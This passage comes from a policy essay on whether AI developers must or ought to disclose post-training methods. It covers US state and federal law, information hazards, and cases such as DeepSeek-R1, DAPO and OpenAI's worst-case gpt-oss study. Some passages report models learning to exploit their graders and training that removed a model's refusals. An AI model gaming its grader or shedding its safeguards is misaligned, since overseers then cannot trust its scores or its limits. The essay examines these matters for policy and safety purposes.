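| Whether the developer bought or licensed it | Yes, about half |
| Whether it includes personal information | No, the people in the simulated offices are invented |
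| Whether it includes aggregate consumer information | No |
| Any cleaning or modification, and its purpose | We dropped tasks that the model always passed or always failed, because it learned nothing from them |
| When the data was collected | Since March 2025, and still continuing |
| When the developer first used it | June 2026 |
| Whether the developer used synthetic data generation | Yes |

It is less clear whether the assumption holds, because the law does not define "data" or "dataset". The law firm Goodwin (2025) thinks the terms broadly mean any item used to train the system. AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* (2024) gives this reading some support, since training "includes testing, validating, or fine tuning" and the summary must cover datasets "used in the development" of the system. The definition doesn't name RL, but "includes" allows for methods it doesn't list,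 and RL adjusts the same weights as fine-tuning.

Collections of tasks are the easy case, because it would be hard to argue that a fixed set of tasks isn't a dataset. SWE-smith, for example, is a fixed set of planted bugs. A developer can count them, name their source and say when it first used them, just as it could for a collection of books.

Graders are harder to classify. The hidden tests stored with a bug and the written checklists for grading office documents work much like labels, since they determine which answers are correct. The law requires developers to disclose the types of labels they use, so a developer should probably disclose that its tasks come with tests or checklists, but it need not publish them. If the grader is a model, the scores it produces are arguably data too, but the model and its instructions are much harder to fit under the law.

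An environment is partly data and partly software. A copy of a travel-booking site contains flight listings and customer records, which the model reads as it works and which could reasonably count as data. The program that runs the site, however, has no obvious number of data points, and nobody collected it over a period of time. On Goodwin's broad reading, the program might still be an item used to train the model, but a developer could reply that several of the twelve questions make no sense for a program.

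It is also unclear whether the model's own attempts at the tasks count as synthetic data. The law defines synthetic data generation as using "seed data" to create artificial data with some of the same statistical characteristics. Recordings of a teacher model imitating human work fit this definition well. An attempt to fix a bug fits it badly, because the attempt starts from a bug report but doesn't resemble one. A developer could therefore argue that RL alone is not synthetic data generation, but it would still need to report using synthetic data generation if it had also trained on the teacher model's recordings.

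A developer therefore has a weak case for leaving its task collections out of the documentation, but a fairly good one for leaving out its environment software and grader code. Even the broadest reading of the law would not make developers explain how to reproduce their training, since it requires only a "high-level summary" of the datasets. The item on cleaning comes closest to describing a method, but in the table it reveals that the developer filtered tasks by difficulty, which any competent rival already knows to do.

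Conventus Law points out that AB 2013 does not define "high-level" and has no compliance mechanism or provision on trade secrets. The lack of a trade secrets provision is one reason the developer xAI challenged the law in court.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the first version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, after agreeing with the legislature to amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes Hochul's complaint that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The amended Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

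New York's amending bill (New York State Senate, 2026) copies California's computing threshold, its ten framework topics and the contents of its transparency report, so New York doesn't require developers to describe their training either. Its framework rule is slightly stricter, because a developer must describe "in detail" how it "handles" each topic, while California asks only how it "approaches" them. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

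New York's law also creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services to administer it. Large developers must register with the office and renew every two years, but the only information the law lists for registration is the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts.

The office's power to make rules may matter more. It can consider new reporting or publication requirements if it finds that they would help safety and transparency. The Act's examples include requiring developers to provide information after a critical safety incident and to send their frameworks to the office. These examples are modest, but the list is open-ended, so the office could plausibly require developers to explain whether training contributed to an incident. A general duty to describe training would be a bigger step, and a developer might argue that the legislature left it out on purpose.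 California's law gives its officials no comparable power. In Illinois, the responsible agency has a narrower power to decide what goes into the annual registration form.

New York legislators are also considering additions to the Act. One state Senate bill provides for third-party verifiers to check whether large developers follow their frameworks. Another would have the new office set minimum standards for the frameworks.

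### What an Illinois auditor may see

Illinois has already enacted an audit requirement. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 7 July 2026, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the law's annual audit requirement has no equivalent in California or New York. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the duties to publish a framework and hire an auditor start a year later.

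Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor checks whether a large developer has complied with the rules on frameworks, transparency reports and truthful statements. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer pays for the audit, but the payment cannot depend on the result.

The auditor must have access to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the Act. But the developer can impose security rules, such as requiring the auditor to read documents on its premises and forbidding copying or note-taking.

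The Act doesn't mention training records, so the auditor's access to them depends on what it has to check. If the developer promises in its framework that graders never see the model's reasoning, the auditor can reasonably ask for the grader settings and training logs. If the developer claims in a transparency report that a model is safe because it was trained without hacking tasks, the auditor may need the list of training environments to tell whether the claim is misleading. But if the developer makes no claims about training in these documents, the auditor has little reason to demand the records, so a developer could limit the audit by promising less.

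This is what each group can see under the Illinois law:

| Material | Public | State officials | Auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework and transparency reports | With redactions | With redactions | In full |
| Summaries of risk from internal use | No | Yes | If needed for the audit |
| Incident reports | Anonymised, combined information | Yes | If needed for the audit |
| Audit report | Summary and redacted report | Redacted report | In full, as its writer |
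| Training records | No | No general right | If needed for the audit |

The state receives surprisingly little. The developer must send the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency a redacted copy of the audit report, and the Act allows the redactions even if these officials ask for access. Another clause exempts any unredacted audit report in the officials' possession from freedom of information requests, so legislators apparently expected that officials might obtain one, though the Act doesn't explain how.

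A private auditor could therefore read details that no Illinois official sees. In the EU, by contrast, the AI Office normally receives the developer's safety report unredacted. The Illinois approach leaves fewer copies of sensitive material outside the company, which is safer if the material would help someone build a dangerous agent. But officials have to trust the auditor's judgement on anything the developer removes.

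The audit report must describe the auditor's methods and "the nature of the information reviewed", so the public should be able to find out whether the auditor looked at training logs, unless the developer redacts that too. The report must also describe any material failure to comply.

California may return to independent safety audits, an idea it dropped from SB 53. PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026) reported on 8 December that state lawmakers want independent safety auditors stationed inside companies building the most advanced models. Auditors who work there all year might see training decisions as they happen, rather than mostly seeing records of them in an annual audit.

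### Federal commitments and proposals

At the federal level, developers have so far made voluntary commitments, signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026. *What's In A Name?* (Arnold & Porter, 2026) explains that "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026) reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. A company could meet both deadlines without publishing anything about its training methods.

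An October proposal from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation comes closer to covering how agents are trained. *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a framework under which companies would disclose how they use AI to develop new models. For an agent, full disclosure could cover much of post-training, because a model may have written the tasks, produced the example recordings and graded the attempts. It would leave out the same work when people did it, so the proposal seems better suited to tracking how automated AI development has become than to explaining what a model learned.

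Congress had several bills pending before the November midterm elections. In June, representatives from both parties released a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that the draft would override state laws on AI development for three years. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warned that the override could include the three frontier developer laws.

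The FRONTIER Act followed in July. It would require model cards, risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, with duties that depend on the developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). In September, two senators from each party proposed disclosure requirements that the Federal Trade Commission would enforce (Gold, *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*, 2026). House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

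Democrats then won both houses of Congress. *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (EconoTimes, 2026), relaying Reuters, reported that they were preparing bills to require independent testing of advanced systems. On 19 November, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published the outline of a bipartisan safety bill (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The outline became a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act.

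By early December there were three main bills, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compared in *The strongest AI bills yet*. All three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. They differ in how the government would learn about a model:

- The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside companies to test models before the companies used them internally or released them.
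- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before release and rely on independent organisations to verify safety.
- Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would also rely on independent organisations, but would set no binding federal safety standards.

These bills concentrate on testing finished models rather than on how developers trained them. One provision of the SAFE AI Act could go further by letting the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department body, require companies to set and keep to limits on "inputs to the development of frontier models". Officials could hardly check such a limit without information about those inputs, which might include RL computation or the use of AI to build environments.

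Hashim and colleagues note that even if Congress passed the SAFE AI Act, most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to survive the midterms, although the new Congress could add a federal standard.

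## What makes a training method dangerous to publish

None of the laws in Europe, California, New York or Illinois defines what makes a training method too dangerous to publish. A developer that wants to withhold a method for safety reasons has to supply its own definition, and so does anyone who wants to check whether the developer is right.

### Bostrom's information hazards

Much of the vocabulary comes from philosophy. In *Information Hazards*, Bostrom (2011) defined an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it. Bostrom catalogued these risks but did not try to estimate how common or serious they are, or to weigh them against the benefits of open information, so calling something an information hazard is not in itself a reason to suppress it.

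A data hazard is specific information that could be used to cause harm, such as Bostrom's examples of the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen and the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon. An idea hazard is a general idea that can lead to harm even without the details. Someone with the right skills who hears that a fission reaction could power a bomb, for example, may be able to work out the rest. Even demonstrating that something is possible can help imitators, because they then know the effort can succeed.

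These types fit the levels of detail fairly well. Naming a training step spreads only the idea, a description adds a few details, and a recipe adds the rest. The reader's skill also matters. A leading lab may find it more useful to learn that a certain kind of RL keeps working as computation grows than to get any settings, since its engineers can find settings themselves. A small team could do much more with the code than with that finding.

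Withholding the recipe therefore protects only against data hazards. If the idea itself is dangerous, the developer would have to keep quiet about the fact that it worked, which is hard while selling the model.

Bostrom also describes attention hazards, which arise when someone points to a potent idea that is already public. There are countless ways to do harm, and an adversary who learns which ones worry the experts has far fewer to consider. A developer who announces that a method is too dangerous to publish also draws attention to it. Bostrom warns that clumsy suppression often backfires, citing *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

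### Four questions to ask about a method

Four questions help to decide whether a training method is hazardous to publish:

- Does it raise a dangerous ability?
- How much does it add to what is already public?
- Who could use it, given what it costs?
- Does it help defenders as much as attackers?

A training method is dangerous to publish if it substantially increases an AI agent's ability to do something dangerous, adds something people could not easily find elsewhere, and is practical for someone who would misuse it. The danger is small if any of these conditions fails. Even when all three hold, publishing may still be right if defenders gain more than attackers.

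Developers' safety frameworks list dangerous abilities. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed twelve of them and found that they concentrate on fixed categories, such as cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and many thresholds relied on words like "severe" without measurable definitions. The frameworks are therefore useful for identifying dangerous abilities, but not for deciding how much of an ability is too much.

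Dangerous methods are harder to identify in agent training, because most of it improves general abilities such as planning, using tools and recovering from mistakes. A method that helps an agent finish a day-long programming job probably also helps it carry out a long cyberattack. Treating every such method as dangerous would include almost every good paper on agent training. A more useful standard is whether the method improves a dangerous ability by a large amount, or by much more than it improves harmless ones.

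Uplift should be measured against what a competent reader could already do with published methods and open models. This comparison has a weakness, which *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) points out for releases of model weights. Each release in a series can add very little, and the series can still push abilities to a dangerous level. The same applies to methods. If 20 papers each raise an agent's success rate at a dangerous task by one percentage point, each looks negligible, but together they could take the rate from 5% to 25%.

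Cost matters because a method is useless without chips, a base model, training environments and people who can get the training to work. Hobbyists and petty criminals could afford a method that costs $1,000 to use, while one that costs $100 million is mostly of interest to states and large companies, many of which could develop something similar themselves. Cost estimates go out of date as chips and open models improve.

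Bostrom gives the example of electromagnetic pulse weapons. The United States depends unusually heavily on electronics, so effective weapons of this kind would help its adversaries more than the United States, and it might reasonably decide not to develop them. In agent training, an account of how agents cheat mostly helps the people who check them. A set of environments for breaking into computer networks helps both attackers and defenders, and which side benefits more depends on whether defenders can find and fix flaws before attackers exploit them.

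### Models, software flaws and trade secrets

Dangerous training methods spread differently from dangerous models, though people often discuss them as if they were the same. Neither can be recalled after release, but anyone with suitable hardware can run a released model immediately, whereas the reader of a training paper still has to do the training. The reader can, however, apply the method to better models as they appear.

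Nobody can patch a training method the way a software owner can patch a vulnerability. A researcher who finds a vulnerability can tell the owner privately, wait for the fix and then publish, when the information is much less useful to attackers. A developer can also delay publishing a training method, but there will be no fix after which publishing becomes safe.

Dangerous methods are most easily confused with secrets that are merely valuable. Bostrom distinguishes the risk that a rival firm obtains a company's intellectual property from the risk that information strengthens an enemy. The system for faster RL training in *DORA* (2026) is an example of the first kind. Its developers stated that their code was "currently confidential" but that the idea was clear enough for others to reproduce, and they gave no safety reason for withholding the code. Faster training lowers costs for everyone,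 including people with bad intentions, but has no special connection to dangerous abilities.

One way to tell a safety motive from a commercial one is to imagine that a careful, well-run competitor obtains the method. A company protecting its profits would mind as much as if any other rival had it, while a company worried about danger should mind much less.

### OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1

On 12 September 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. The announcement, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), reported that o1's performance "consistently improves with more reinforcement learning" and with more time to think. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics contest for American high school students, o1 averaged 74%, compared with 12% for OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o.

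OpenAI announced that large-scale RL on reasoning worked, but didn't explain how to do it. It also hid o1's raw chain of thought from users, partly for competitive advantage and partly so that it could monitor reasoning it had not trained to look acceptable. Outsiders searched the announcement's wording for clues, as in Interconnects' *Reverse engineering OpenAI's o1*. *o1 a technical primer* explored four hypotheses about how the model worked.

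Just over four months later, on 20 January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model. R1 matched o1 on benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1*. DeepSeek released the weights for download and described the training in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

The central method behind DeepSeek's R1 was simple. DeepSeek took a language model with 671 billion weights and gave it questions in mathematics, coding and logic that a program could mark. The model made 16 attempts at each question, and GRPO, a reinforcement learning (RL) algorithm, reinforced the attempts with correct answers in the right format. In 10,400 training steps, this first version, R1-Zero, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on the AIME, a mathematics competition. To make R1 itself, DeepSeek added supervised fine-tuning and more RL, mainly so that the model would write readably and handle ordinary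 requests.

*Nature* published a peer-reviewed version on 17 September 2025. In response to the reviewers, DeepSeek had clarified technical details and the kinds of data it used, and it had also disclosed the cost for the first time, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. The expanded paper includes training settings, prompts and counts of examples. It puts the training at 147,000 chip-hours, or $294,000 at an assumed $2 per hour. That figure excludes preparatory experiments on a smaller model and the roughly $6 million DeepSeek had spent on the base model. Imitators could avoid spending that $6 million by downloading the base model. DeepSeek did not publish the training data.

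Others quickly reproduced parts of the work. By the end of January 2025, a team led by Jiayi Pan, a doctoral student at Berkeley, had spent about $30 training a model with 3 billion weights to check its own work and search for solutions (Çitak (2025), *Berkeley Researchers Recreate DeepSeek AI’s Core for Just $30*). The article's headline overstates the result, since the team's own description of *TinyZero* limits the reproduction to multiplication and a number puzzle called Countdown.

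Hugging Face started a more ambitious project, Open-R1, to build a copy of R1 with every component public. One of the company's engineers disputed DeepSeek's description of R1 as open source, according to SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face wants to reverse-engineer DeepSeek’s R1 reasoning model* (2025). After a week, Hugging Face's *Open-R1* team had matched DeepSeek's reported scores on a mathematics benchmark. This confirmed the results but was only the first step towards repeating the training.

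The best evidence on how much the missing details were worth comes from *DAPO* (2025), published on 17 March 2025 by researchers at ByteDance and two universities. They complained that both OpenAI and DeepSeek had concealed key details. Starting from Qwen2.5-32B, an open model that DeepSeek had also used for an experiment, they ran ordinary GRPO and scored 30 on the AIME, far below DeepSeek's 47. They then made a series of changes, each on top of the last:

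| Training method | AIME 2024 score |
|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | 30 |
| Ignore answers cut off for length | 36 |
| Let unlikely tokens gain probability faster | 38 |
| Penalise overlong answers gradually | 41 |
| Average the training loss over tokens instead of answers | 42 |
| Drop questions the model always gets right or always gets wrong | 50 |

DeepSeek's first description left a well-equipped team 17 points short, but the team closed that gap within eight weeks of R1's release. It then published its code and data so that others could repeat the training. By April 2026, *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026) could use DAPO as a standard tool, and it trained models with about 7 billion weights, each in under 24 hours, on 64 Huawei chips.

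The timing doesn't prove that OpenAI's announcement caused R1. DeepSeek's researchers proposed GRPO in 2024 and may have been working towards a reasoning model anyway. People at OpenAI also suspected that DeepSeek had trained R1 on the outputs of OpenAI's models, in which case access to those models would have mattered as well as the idea. DeepSeek denied copying OpenAI's reasoning examples, but acknowledged that its base model was trained on AI-generated text from the web. Lewis Tunstall, a Hugging Face engineer who reviewed the *Nature* paper, could not rule out copying, but told Scientific American that replications by other labs suggested the method worked well enough without it.

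DeepSeek's recipe for training R1 clearly added a lot to public knowledge, but it was several steps away from producing a dangerous agent. Huan Sun, a researcher at Ohio State University, thought that R1 might have inspired almost all RL work on language models in 2025. The recipe was also cheap enough for many companies to use and, on narrow tasks, for students. It raised general reasoning ability, mostly in mathematics and coding. R1 could not use tools, and DeepSeek had done little RL on software engineering because each attempt took so long to evaluate. DeepSeek's researchers did remark, however, that an RL environment for tool use would not be hard to build.

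DeepSeek's openness also helped defenders. Tunstall argued that without it, evaluating whether such systems pose risks becomes very hard. In Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*, another reviewer, Subbarao Kambhampati, said that DeepSeek had "basically showed its hand", so others could verify and improve its algorithms.

On balance, the recipe does not meet the test for a hazardous method unless a large rise in general ability counts as dangerous in itself. By that standard, OpenAI's announcement is also a concern, since the idea may have helped the strongest competitors most. In its ethics statement, DeepSeek concentrates on the released model. It warns that users could trick R1 into giving dangerous instructions, that better reasoning could make those instructions more practical, and that further training could remove the model's safeguards.

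### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before OpenAI released the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, Wallace and colleagues trained the larger one to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, and to stop refusing dangerous requests. They wanted to know how dangerous a determined attacker could make it. They assumed this attacker had technical expertise, good RL infrastructure and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, but could not build a comparable model from scratch.

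Under OpenAI's internal framework, a model reaches the "High" threshold in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The retrained model almost never refused, and it improved on many of the biology tests. It still did worse than o3, an OpenAI model below that threshold, on all but one of OpenAI's tests, and it led by one point on the exception. On tests by the nonprofit SecureBio, it scored about the same as o3 and roughly three to five points above DeepSeek's best open model at the time.

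In cybersecurity, the extra training raised the model's score on professional-level exercises by less than the margin of error. In simulated networks, where an attack needs a long chain of steps, the model solved nothing without hints. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as poor time management, trouble with tools and giving up too soon on promising approaches.

Those failures suggest that ordinary agent training, with no mention of hacking, could have improved this model's attacking ability more than specialised training did. A developer that withheld only its security environments might therefore be withholding the less dangerous part of its training. However, this result comes from one 2025 model, and a model with better general skills might learn much more from the same exercises.

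Wallace and colleagues considered whether their paper would help attackers. They decided that the benefits of openness outweighed the risk because they shared "only high-level details" of the procedure, and they did not release the retrained weights. They did report several approaches that had barely helped, which could save an attacker some time but also lets other developers know what the team has ruled out.

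The decision looks right on the four questions. The abilities were dangerous, but people had already published many open models with their refusals removed, so the basic idea was not new. The procedure was out of reach for most individuals. Other developers of open models gained a way to look for serious risks before an irreversible release. The paper admits one weakness in its comparison with rival open models. The team did not give those models the same worst-case training, so it probably underestimated what attackers could already do with them and overstated the added risk from gpt-oss.

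OpenAI's model card for gpt-oss notes that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the testing. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, also reviewed it under a nondisclosure agreement. OpenAI gave METR an early draft, transcripts of tests on another model, and a detailed description of the training data and tasks, so METR saw material about the procedure that the public did not.

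METR made 17 recommendations, six of them urgent. OpenAI counted nine as adopted. METR's table adds up to eight, with five of the urgent ones implemented and the sixth partly addressed. The sixth was to set clear criteria for when a model counts as High. OpenAI replied that it had set thresholds for biology and chemistry in advance, but it did not share them, the reasoning behind them or how it had set them. The public can therefore read that the model stayed below a dangerous level but cannot check where that level was.

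The review was also narrow. OpenAI accepted only recommendations it could carry out in 14 business days with data it could obtain, and METR did not assess whether releasing the weights was a good idea. OpenAI asked for one substantive cut from METR's published account, a reference to differences between the draft and the final paper. METR said its conclusions had not changed.

### Open training material for security agents

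The exercises in the gpt-oss study were largely public. They were "capture the flag" challenges, in which a player breaks into a deliberately flawed program or website to find a hidden piece of text called the flag. Wallace and colleagues trained on 264 of them, at high school, university and unclassified levels, from competitions such as CSAW, SekaiCTF and Google's. The SekaiCTF organisers had published source code and solutions. New York University also hosts a collection, described in its title as an open-source benchmark for evaluating language models.

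A good reason to publish a collection of hacking challenges is that people need them to test whether a model can hack. But a challenge with a flag is also a ready-made RL task, with the flawed program as the environment and the flag check as a simple, reliable grader. A university that releases challenges to evaluate agents therefore also releases material for training them, whether or not it intends to.

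Suppose a university team went further and published an agent trained on these challenges, along with its environments and code. There is a good case for doing so, even though the ability is dangerous and the training might be fairly cheap. The challenges are already public, human security professionals learn from similar ones, and training on them barely improved the model in the gpt-oss study. Defenders could also use the agent to look for flaws in their own systems.

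The case for publishing would be weaker for a method that taught agents to work through a realistic company network from start to finish without human help. Wallace and colleagues expect most catastrophic harm in cybersecurity to come from advanced attackers who use AI to operate on a larger scale, and these attackers can afford a lot of training. Such a method would also add far more to what is public, because the 2025 exercises contained nothing as complex as a real company's systems. The team behind it should at least consider publishing its results and a description of the method, but giving the environments only to defenders it has checked.

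### When the warning contains the method

Researchers sometimes discover that a common training practice teaches models to cheat. *DeepSeek-R1* describes a mild example. DeepSeek used another model to grade responses to requests with no single correct answer. As training went on, the trained model learned to exploit the grader, so its scores kept rising while it got worse at competitive programming. DeepSeek therefore used programs to grade reasoning questions, and used the grader model's scores only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final round of RL.

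This warning, like the list of cheats that He and colleagues published, is also useful engineering advice. A model that cheats its grader is usually a worse product as well as a less trustworthy one, so DeepSeek could not have explained the problem properly without helping its competitors.

The harder case is a fault that makes a model more dangerous without making it less useful. The fault Anthropic discovered, in which some environments had rewarded guessing login credentials, is closer to this. Anyone with full instructions for reproducing it could check their own environments for the same fault or deliberately build a model that cheats.

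The question about existing knowledge favours publication here. Developers who use the practice are already producing the fault, most of them without realising it, so a warning mainly changes the behaviour of people who want to avoid the fault. Someone who wants a model that breaks rules usually has more direct ways to get one. The warning still carries an attention hazard, but most of the people who notice it can do something about the problem.

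Researchers can resolve most of the remaining cases by choosing how much detail to publish. A useful warning has to identify the practice, describe the resulting behaviour and explain how to test for it. It rarely needs to include the exact tasks that produced the strongest effect. If those tasks reliably taught models to do something seriously harmful, the researchers could publish the warning without them and share them privately with other developers and outside evaluators, who could then confirm the finding.

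## The argument for withholding training methods

Even a method that is dangerous to publish may not be worth keeping secret. Others might discover it next month anyway, or the secrecy might do more harm than the method would. The full argument for withholding needs five premises:

1. Post-training methods add a lot of dangerous ability to a model.
2. Other people would not soon find those methods without help.
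3. Publishing them helps people who want to do harm more than it helps defenders.
4. The delay that secrecy gains is worth having.
5. The delay is worth more than what science and public oversight lose.

### Who makes the argument

OpenAI wrote in its 2018 charter that it expected to publish less over time because of safety and security concerns. The same year, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a safety research group in Berkeley, decided to keep its new results private unless it had a specific reason to release them.

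Anthropic used a broad version of the argument in November 2026. METR had assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the published account. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That description covers almost any good training method, including those unrelated to weapons or hacking.

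METR made a narrower case about misuse in an earlier essay, warning that malicious actors might steal "algorithmic secrets", build their own models and use them to do harm. It accepted that transparency sometimes conflicts with security, but wanted developers to be much more open about their safety policies.

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, examines how companies could protect their methods. It deliberately takes no position on which methods to share, and says it is highly contested whether wide diffusion is good or bad for society.

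### How much ability post-training adds

Progress at the frontier sped up once developers began using RL to train models to reason. The best score on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale, has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. This comparison probably overstates the effect of the training methods, because reasoning models also do more computation for each answer.

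Kaplan also points out that pretraining loss doesn't reflect the effects of reinforcement learning (RL). It measures how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training, so two models with the same loss can differ a great deal as agents.

Post-training is more of a worry than pretraining because it costs less. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues single it out because methods such as fine-tuning are cheap and fairly simple, so a small team or even one person could use them to strengthen a model that someone else has published. To use a better pretraining method, the same team would have to pay to train a new model.

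It is less clear how much of the added ability is dangerous. When OpenAI trained gpt-oss on hacking exercises, the model barely improved at hacking, and most of its failures came from general weaknesses. Single methods also tend to add little. In He and colleagues' bug-repair runs, the better averaging method raised the validation score by about three percentage points. So the premise is true of post-training as a whole and of rare breakthroughs such as RL for reasoning, but it is far from true of a typical paper on agent training.

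### How soon others find a method

Other developers have often reproduced major advances within months. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. A small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months of its release, despite limited public information. Several labs, including DeepSeek, also followed OpenAI's o1 within months.

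Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, an analysis for the industry newsletter SemiAnalysis, write that "nothing stays secret forever". They describe this as a cycle in which a leading lab jumps ahead, its rivals identify and reverse-engineer the key advances, and the gap closes.

How long a secret lasts depends partly on whether outsiders can see it in the product. Some advantages last weeks, and others could last years. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that outsiders could tell that reasoning models existed, while a subtle training trick may leave no trace. They found no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to protect, and some of the most important insights are so compact that an employee could reveal them in a conversation at a party.

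A training method that developers withhold may still be stolen or leaked. AI policy researcher Helen Toner told a US Senate committee in April 2026 that American AI companies are vulnerable to hacking and to insiders. But Toner (2026) also warned against assuming that Chinese advances come only from theft, because Chinese scientists and engineers are innovative.

Even if nobody discovers or steals a method, general progress makes it less valuable. Suppose a method lets a developer reach some level of ability with $g$ times less computation, and other improvements reduce the computation needed by a factor of $r$ each year. Someone without the method catches up after

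$$t = 12 \times \frac{\log g}{\log r} \text{ months.}$$

If a method cuts the computation needed by a factor of three, and other progress cuts it by a factor of three a year, which is roughly the historical rate for pretraining, the advantage lasts 12 months. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) includes post-training and estimates that the computation needed to match an existing model fell by a factor of 16 to 60 a year between 2023 and 2025. At those rates, the same advantage lasts about three to five months. Developers published a lot and learned from each other during that period, so progress would probably be slower if everyone withheld their methods.

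Environments are a partial exception. Building a copy of a travel-booking site takes time and money but no special insight, so a developer that withholds its environments makes imitation more expensive without hiding any idea.

### How far open models trail closed ones

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, give a rough idea of how quickly other developers catch up with the leaders. The usual measure is how long ago the best closed models were as capable as the best open model is now. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by scaling01, calls this the backward-looking gap. The forward-looking gap is how long the open model's developer will need to reach today's frontier. It is more relevant to withholding but can only be forecast.

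The main measurements in 2026 come from three organisations. Epoch AI lists its findings in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests Chinese models, for example in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested hacking ability in UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

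| Source and date | Ability | Open model | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May | General | The best since January | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, May | General | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July | General | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July | Cybersecurity | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| UK AISI, July | Cybersecurity | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October | Cybersecurity | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

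How far open models lag depends on the test. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, puts the gap at four to six months on tests whose questions are public and eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can train for a public test, deliberately or not. CAISI has a private test in which models rewrite software tools in another programming language. GLM-5.2 scored 42% on it, compared with 61% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 80% for Claude Mythos Preview.

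It is also unclear whether the gap is growing. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that the general gap had widened slightly since October 2025. UK AISI found that the gap in hacking ability had narrowed from the six to ten months seen through most of 2025. Cloutier and colleagues calculate that open models took 8.5 months to match the first reasoning model, but only five to six months to match the first models of the current period, in which agents matter most.

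A model can be only months behind the leading ones and still be much less capable. In July, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 did better at hacking than GLM-5.2, the best open model in June. But *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious kind of exploit, which lets an attacker run any code on the target. The leading closed models achieved it on an average of 20 out of 41 tasks.

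### Why the delay is not a measure of secrecy

The developers of open models have less know-how and much less computing power than the leading developers. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent over ten times more on computation in 2025 than the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined. A developer with less computing power runs fewer experiments and trains smaller models, so it would trail even if it knew every method the leaders use.

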